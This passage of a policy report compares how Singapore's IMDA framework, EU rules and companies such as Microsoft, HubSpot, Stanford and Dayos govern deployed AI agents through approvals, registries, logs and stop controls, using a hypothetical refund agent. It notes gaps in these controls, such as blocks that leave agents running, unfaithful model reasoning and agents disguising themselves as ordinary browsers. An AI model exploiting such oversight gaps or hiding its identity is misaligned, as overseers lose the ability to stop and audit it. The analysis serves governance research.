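Singapore's framework clearly draws on some academic ideas. IMDA cites *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng and colleagues, when it describes how involved a person may be in an agent's work. IMDA merges the paper's collaborator and consultant levels, which reduces the five levels to four. This is simpler, but a company could overlook whether its employees can take over a claim, as a collaborator can.

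The framework also cites an earlier Gradient Institute paper on risks between agents and thanks the institute for its feedback, which makes this the best-documented case of research informing guidance. IMDA cites *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, which explains why existing login systems work poorly when agents create other agents. It also cites Anthropic's research when it warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what an agent did.

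Other similarities are much weaker evidence of influence. IMDA's unique identities resemble the agent IDs that Chan and colleagues proposed, and its concern with accountability resembles Kolt's, but it cites neither. Companies were giving employees and software separate accounts long before anyone wrote about agent IDs, so IMDA and Chan and colleagues could both have drawn on that practice. IMDA also recommends approvals, monitoring and a way to stop agents, as Shavit and colleagues did in 2023. Its reading list includes other OpenAI guides but not their white paper.

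Industry had a larger documented role than universities. IMDA thanks more than 60 organisations outside government, of which most are companies and none are universities. This probably helps explain why the advice is practical and flexible, with few fixed limits. Companies know what they can carry out, but they also have an interest in rules that are easy to meet.

There is less evidence that academic work influenced the American and European texts. NIST invited comments on its paper, but that does not show that researchers changed anything. The Commission's explanation of how the Act covers agents cites the law and the code of practice, not academic work. *Ahead of the Curve* asked for clarification and the Commission later published some, but the timing alone does not show that the paper prompted it.

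### What none of them requires

The table compares Singapore's advice with the binding EU rules. It omits NIST's draft, which does not yet impose or recommend a finished set of controls.

| Safeguard | Singapore's advice | EU rules for high-risk agents | EU rules for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier for each agent | Yes | Registration of the system, but no identifier for each running agent | No |
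| Company's own list of agents | Yes | No | No |
| Approval before serious actions | Yes, at points the company chooses | A way to override and stop the system, but no general list of approval points | No |
| Activity log | Yes | Yes | No |
| Proof that reviewers catch mistakes | Tracking of rejections and response times | No minimum success rate | No |
| Shutdown and retirement | Ways to take agents offline and remove unneeded identities, but no full procedure | A stop function and long-term storage of the provider's documents, but no retirement procedure | No |

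None of these texts requires a cap on an agent's total spending, although such a cap would have limited the blender refunds. They also do not require companies to show that they can find and stop every agent started by another agent, or to have an independent test of whether their reviewers notice bad decisions. A shared identity system that would let people recognise and verify agents online is also only a proposal, from the European think tank CEPS (2026).

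The retailer could therefore deploy its refund agent without a registry, a daily cap or a retirement plan and still comply with the EU AI Act. Singapore's framework would give it good reasons to do more, but IMDA lets each organisation decide how much remaining risk to accept. The retailer might accept a possible loss of $27,000 in a weekend. Its customers have no say in that decision, though some of them would wait for refunds while employees fixed the problem.

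## What companies that deploy agents do

The law leaves most decisions about office agents to the companies that run them. In 2025, the companies researchers could reach mostly limited their agents to short tasks with a person nearby. There is much less public information about their other controls, and very little about how well any of these controls work.

### How much freedom agents get

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams with deployed agents and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. The main figures come from only the 86 responses that described an agent in production or in a pilot. Some figures rest on fewer responses because respondents could skip questions.

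Among 60 deployed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. If these were a random sample, the margin of error on the first figure would be about 12 percentage points. The number of steps is also a poor measure of how much damage an agent can do. The refund agent handled the cracked kettle in three passes and requested the payment on the second, so a ten-step limit would not have prevented any of the blender refunds.

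In 16 of the 20 interview cases, people had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but cannot set itself a different goal. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in a sandbox closed off from live systems.

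Several teams also restricted what their agents could change. An agent that investigates software outages can write a report for an engineer but cannot change the live system. Another has the same permissions as the employee using it. De Macedo would probably count both as real controls, because they work whether or not the model obeys its instructions.

Of the agents, 52% mainly served employees and 40% served outside customers. Teams told Pan and colleagues that they started inside the company because mistakes there do less harm and experts are available to notice them. Agents that dealt with outsiders had tighter restrictions, such as fixed sequences of actions and mandatory approval at critical steps.

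The agents could wait for a person partly because most of them didn't have to respond quickly. Two-thirds could take minutes or longer, and 15 of the 20 interview cases could run in the background. This approach will not suit every job, because a voice agent talking to a customer can't pause for an hour while a supervisor reads a request.

### How companies check the work

Human review was also the most common way to check whether an agent's output was correct. Of 31 deployed agents, 74% relied on it, 52% used a language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. Many combined these methods. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also used human reviewers, for example by sending the judge's low-confidence cases to experts and having them check a random sample of the others.

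Pan and colleagues recorded only whether people checked the work, not how many mistakes they caught, and reviewers in experiments have missed a lot.

Only five of the 20 teams had built a benchmark, a set of test tasks with known answers. The others compared versions on live work, asked users for feedback or monitored the agent in production. The team behind the insurance agent learned about some mistakes only through financial losses or delays for patients. The lack of fixed tests matters most when a model changes. New models sometimes broke existing agents, and one team had to keep an old model running alongside its replacement.

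The study probably makes deployed agents look better controlled than they are. Respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks, most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and companies with embarrassing practices had little reason to take part. Some of the researchers work at IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Amazon, Google and other companies that sell agents supported the work with gifts. However, the interviewers had no connection to the organisations they interviewed, and Pan and colleagues present the results as qualitative evidence rather than precise estimates of how common each practice is.

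### Signs of change in 2026

Agents improved quickly after Pan and colleagues finished collecting data, so companies could have relaxed these limits. The Gradient Institute's consultations in mid-2026 suggest that most had not done so for public-facing agents. Reid and colleagues spoke to people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial services and start-ups, and found two dominant patterns. Companies gave broader tasks to internal agents whose results someone could check, such as coding and research assistants. They limited external agents to narrow, high-volume jobs, such as extracting information from submitted documents. An agent that answered customers' questions would follow a handbook and refuse to answer if it found no relevant source.

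Even start-ups, which can usually accept more risk, were mostly selling tightly scoped agents. Reid and colleagues could not yet identify viable uses for flexible, highly autonomous agents that deal with the public. They thank only ten people for advice on industry practice, so these are well-informed impressions from a small group.

Companies have gone further with internal agents. Stability Solutions, which builds blockchain software, runs 26 agents around the clock across almost the whole company, according to IMDA. The agents write code, fix network problems and share information between teams. When the company built its first agent for outsiders, it gave that agent a separate, curated memory and had employees vet each outside message before the agent saw it. Stability expects to drop the vetting as the agent becomes more reliable.

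Coding is also moving towards less human approval. Anthropic, for example, has switched to an automated check by default. The studies don't measure a trend across the economy because they asked different people different questions, but the gap between internal and external agents appears in both years.

### What the makers of agents disclose

A company that buys an agent depends on what the supplier reveals about it. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, as of 31 December 2025. They used only public sources and corrections from the developers, and did not test the agents' behaviour.

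| Subject | What they found | What a buyer still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Safety information | Nothing public for 135 of 240 entries, or 56% | Whether the developer ran tests and kept the results private |
| Stopping the agent | 20 of 30 products had a documented way to pause or stop | Whether it also stops work already in progress |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 21 of 30 had no documented default | What the agent does in practice |
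| Identifying the agent to websites | 7 of 30 published stable details that a website could check | Whether the other 23 could identify themselves in some other way |

A company may have a control, such as a stop button, without documenting it publicly. Staufer and colleagues wrote "none found" when they could find no public information, and "none" only when they could confirm that something did not exist. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

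A company can document a control without showing that it works. HubSpot's Breeze, a product for building business agents, had undergone penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system. HubSpot named the testing firm but did not publish the method or the results. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent provides better evidence of its identity. It was the only one of the 30 products to sign its requests cryptographically, and any website can check the signature.

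Enterprise products, the ones businesses are most likely to deploy, were the least open about safety. Information was missing for 66% of their safety entries, compared with 44% for chat products. Enterprise suppliers tended to publish security and data protection certificates, which are useful but don't show how often an agent takes a wrong action.

Four products, including Breeze and IBM's watsonx, could run autonomously but had no documented stop option. On some enterprise platforms, a customer could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. A retailer with 40 agents on such a platform would have to shut down all of them to stop one faulty refund agent. Before signing the contract, the retailer should ask whether it can stop agents individually.

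### Registries and identities in Microsoft's products

Microsoft's Agent 365, a product for managing a company's agents, includes a registry similar to the one proposed for the retailer. Microsoft says the registry lists the agents connected to its Copilot assistant, with their data sources, permissions and possible actions, and identifies any whose creators have left the company. Administrators can also set rules that automatically flag ownerless agents or block risky ones, according to Microsoft's overview.

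Microsoft gives each agent in Agent 365 its own identity, called an Entra Agent ID. Microsoft says agents built in Foundry, a platform for professional developers, get one too. With these IDs, the retailer would not need a shared login, but the IDs alone would not let its bank identify which agent had requested a refund.

The controls are less uniform than a single list of agents might suggest. Microsoft documents several limits in its instructions for administrators:

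| Action | What it does | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Install | An administrator reviews the permissions an agent requests and consents to them | The review is only as good as the administrator's understanding of the agent |
| Block | Nobody in the organisation can use the agent | For agents built in Foundry or SharePoint, this affects only Copilot's chat |
| Assign a new owner | The new owner can edit the agent and see its files, and the old one loses all access | Works only for shared agents from two of Microsoft's building tools |
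| Delete | Removes the agent and its files permanently | The instructions cover only agents from the simplest Copilot tool |

The limit on blocking matters most in an emergency. If the retailer had built its refund agent in Foundry and connected it directly to the support inbox, the agent could keep paying claims after an administrator pressed "block". To stop it, the retailer would have to cut off the agent's access to the payment system. Deletion also needs care because it is irreversible, and the retailer might still need some of the files to explain an old refund.

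Many companies run agents on more than one supplier's platform. WWT, a Microsoft partner, reposted an announcement that Microsoft's Agent 365 could find agents on Amazon's and Google's clouds, a feature then still in preview. The ability to start, stop or delete those agents was to follow. Microsoft also offers policies that help stop unapproved agents, beginning with OpenClaw, from running on employees' own computers.

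Microsoft also sells or gives away tools for runtime enforcement. InfoQ (2026) describes a gateway in Foundry that checks who is making a request, limits usage and enforces policies. The free Agent Governance Toolkit adds fixed rules that intercept an agent's actions, according to Microsoft (2026). These sources show that customers can buy or install such controls, but not how many customers switch them on or how many bad actions the controls block.

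### Approvals in products

In HubSpot's Breeze, actions require approval by default, but a business can remove that requirement when it sets up an agent. Staufer and colleagues found that agents triggered automatically, for instance by a change in a database, can run in the background without approval. An employee who tests Breeze by chatting with it may therefore see many more approval requests than the finished agent will make once it runs automatically.

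Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, requires different permissions depending on an action's risk. As IMDA describes it, the agent can read files freely but needs permission to edit them, and that permission lasts for one session. A user can permanently approve a command for a project, but CodeBuddy asks again if a later version looks suspicious. For example, it would ask again if a developer had approved a command that fetches documentation and the agent then added an instruction to write a file.

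This reduces the number of requests without giving the agent unlimited permission. But it relies on software to detect that the command has changed, so users who approve commands permanently are trusting that software as well as the agent. CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language, which should help people who would otherwise approve them without understanding them.

### Rules that deployers set for themselves

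Stanford University's *AI Security Framework (AISF)* sorts agents by whom they act for. An individual agent works for one person under that person's login. An internal workflow agent acts for a department, while an external-facing agent deals with people such as applicants, patients or donors on Stanford's behalf. If one agent calls another, the rules for the stricter category apply to the whole system.

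The person or department deploying an agent also rates its risk as low, moderate or high. If the risk is low or moderate, they complete a checklist and can then deploy it immediately. High-risk agents, and tools from suppliers that Stanford has not approved, need a separate assessment of the risks to data. This avoids a long queue for harmless agents, but a rating that is too low can let a high-risk agent skip the assessment. Under these rules, the refund agent would be external-facing. If the head of customer service rated it as a moderate risk, it could go live without the separate assessment.

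Stanford's framework covers an agent's whole life, including retirement, which TADL leaves out. The deployer tests a "kill switch" before launch. The agent goes back for review if it gets a new model, a new tool or a wider audience, or after a near miss. When the agent is retired, the owner cancels its credentials, updates its record and, for departmental agents, keeps the logs. The list of retirement steps does not include handing over unfinished work, which would leave the retailer's open claims without an owner.

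Stanford University describes the framework as "not a policy or a mandate", although people who certify an agent inaccurately can face disciplinary action. The framework is good evidence of what a large deployer thinks its staff should do, but much weaker evidence of whether they do it.

Microsoft also publishes its agent rules for its own employees, in *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance*. Simple agents that only look up information need no review. Agents that can change data or take actions need security, privacy and other reviews before they enter the company's catalogue. Teams must periodically confirm that they are still responsible for their agents. When an employee leaves, Microsoft deletes their personal agents. This is a good way to avoid leaving personal agents without an owner, provided that nobody else depends on them.

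Professional developers at Microsoft register new agents on an internal platform, and the company expects the agents to comply with its policies within 14 days. Microsoft has found that agents tend to fall out of compliance when the policies change. These details come from a Microsoft guide that also markets the products it describes, so the company has a reason to emphasise what went well.

### Company cases from Singapore

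Companies contributed their own cases to Singapore's framework. Dayos, which sells business automation, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. IMDA reports that Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. It then divided the requests into three tiers:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
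|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them with the user's confirmation, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Corrections to links between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases of live software | Nothing |

The retailer could copy this method, but the first tier is weak because the person who requests an action also confirms it. At the retailer, the equivalent would be customers confirming their own refunds. Self-confirmation works when an employee wants a new password, but fails when a thief is impersonating the employee. Dayos also treats these actions as fully reversible, but revoking someone's access does not undo what they have already read.

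The drug company MSD grades its agents on five levels of agency, taking into account their permissions, their data and the amount of human oversight. According to IMDA, agents at low levels get a quick review and those in the middle get an impact assessment. MSD wants software to enforce policies on agents at the highest levels while they run, but it was still building that software when IMDA published the case. By default, MSD also restricts agents that come with other companies' software to that software, so an agent inside a sales tool, for example, could not act on MSD's research systems.

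Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources signs a credential that states which records the agent may use and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware checks every action against those limits and logs any action it blocks. The agent sees only reference numbers, not salaries or bank details. The retailer had no such cap on the total during the weekend of the blender refunds.

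Other companies leave the final decision to people. The bank OCBC uses agents to draft memos about where a client's wealth came from, and X0PA's recruitment agents leave shortlisting and hiring to people. Most of these cases describe a design without measuring its errors. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but that figure doesn't measure how many requests the agent handled wrongly. Companies also have little reason to give a government case studies of their failures.

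### What the surveys can support

Surveys reach more companies than interviews do, but their questions are often vaguer. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in June and July 2025, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. "Experimenting" could mean anything from one employee trying a tool to a large deployment. McKinsey also sells advice on AI, so it benefits if the subject seems urgent.

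In the Cloud Security Alliance's January 2026 survey, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents. This survey is more relevant to governance, but a seller of control tools paid for it. Salerno and colleagues' survey on permission requests covers individuals' habits, not their employers' rules.

The samples and questions differ too much to combine these figures into one estimate of how well companies govern agents. The figures are most useful where they agree with other kinds of evidence. For example, the low share of companies with a process for retiring agents is consistent with Microsoft's patchy tools for deleting agents and assigning them new owners.

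### Proposals and practice compared

| Mechanism | What researchers propose | What companies are documented doing | Strength of the evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | A named person for each important decision and safeguard | Stanford University assigns an owner according to the type of agent | Written rules from a few organisations | Whether owners have the power and time to intervene |
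| Autonomy levels | More autonomy only after good results | Short workflows and tiers based on risk | Fairly good for 2025, thinner for 2026 | How much evidence justifies moving up a level |
| Approval points | Consent before serious or irreversible actions | Approval for edits, commands and critical steps | Good evidence that approvals exist | Some products let agents skip them in the background |
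| Human review | Tests of whether reviewers catch mistakes | People check most deployed agents' work | Moderate for the practice, weak for its results | Hardly any figures on mistakes caught |
| Agent identifiers | IDs that other organisations can verify | Microsoft gives agents their own IDs, and 7 of 30 products identify themselves stably to websites | Documentation, with some outside checks | Most IDs are of little use to a bank or a website |
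| Agent registries | Complete lists, sometimes shared between companies | Internal lists that flag missing owners | Product documentation | Agents on other platforms, and agents nobody registered |
| Activity logs | Complete records that the agent cannot alter | 10 of 30 products show detailed traces of actions | Public documentation | Proof that nothing is missing |
| Runtime enforcement | Rules that take earlier steps into account | Read-only access, sandboxes, gateways and spending caps | Interviews and company descriptions | Little sign of rules based on earlier steps |
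| Stopping | A tested stop that covers every agent involved | 20 of 30 products document a way to pause or stop | Documentation, not tests | Unfinished actions, and agents started by other agents |
| Testing and change | Repeated tests after every important change | Five of 20 teams had a benchmark | Small interview study | A fixed set of tests to repeat |
| Retirement | Cancelled access, transferred work and preserved logs | Rules at a few deployers, and deletion tools for some agents | Written rules and a survey paid for by a seller | A full procedure that companies actually use |

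### Why the gaps persist

Most of the controls that companies have adopted take little effort to run. Once an engineer makes a database read-only, the restriction applies to every action an agent takes. Testing reviewers or building a benchmark takes skilled people away from other work. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed spent months collecting and labelling test data. Retirement procedures are easy to postpone, because an idle agent causes little trouble until someone misuses its access.

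Agents and the tools for managing them are also changing faster than most companies can rewrite their procedures. A company may finish documenting one version of an agent just as its supplier releases the next. Controls that don't depend on the details of a model, such as a cap on total payments, should outlast a long list of instructions.

Some problems are outside a deployer's control. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot cannot anticipate every use of its platform, and its customers cannot inspect the model. Suppliers can also change the rules. According to Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365*, agents registered only through an older interface would stop working unless customers registered them again before 15 June 2026. This deadline is an effective way to enforce registration, but it could also have stopped a useful agent because an administrator missed a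 notice.

The row for identifiers that outsiders can check is the weakest, probably because companies have little incentive to provide them. The retailer benefits from its own registry, but when an agent identifies itself to banks and websites, they get most of the benefit. An agent that identifies itself is also easier to block. Six of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined made their web traffic look like an ordinary person using Chrome. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent.

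Companies divide their effort between governing an agent and getting it to work at all. When Pan and colleagues asked about development priorities, 38% of respondents put technical performance, including reliability, first, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. The other 97% may still have addressed governance, since short workflows and human checks serve both purposes and developers may think of them as engineering. But companies are likely to postpone work that only improves governance, such as keeping a registry up to date.

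### Ideas travel both ways

Company staff write some of the research, so research and practice overlap more than the table suggests. OpenAI published the white paper by Shavit and colleagues, two of the AgentBound researchers work at eBay, and Agentic Configuration Management came from PwC. Researchers at companies know which controls are practical there, but they may also prefer to study problems that their employers' products can solve.

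Companies' practices have also shaped official advice. When IMDA recommends that agents follow fixed procedures, it cites a system that the delivery and ride-hailing company Grab built for its own agents. Academic ideas seem to reach deployers more slowly and often indirectly. Stanford University researchers contributed to *Measuring Agents in Production*, but the five sources the university lists for its own framework are all standards, laws or industry guidance.
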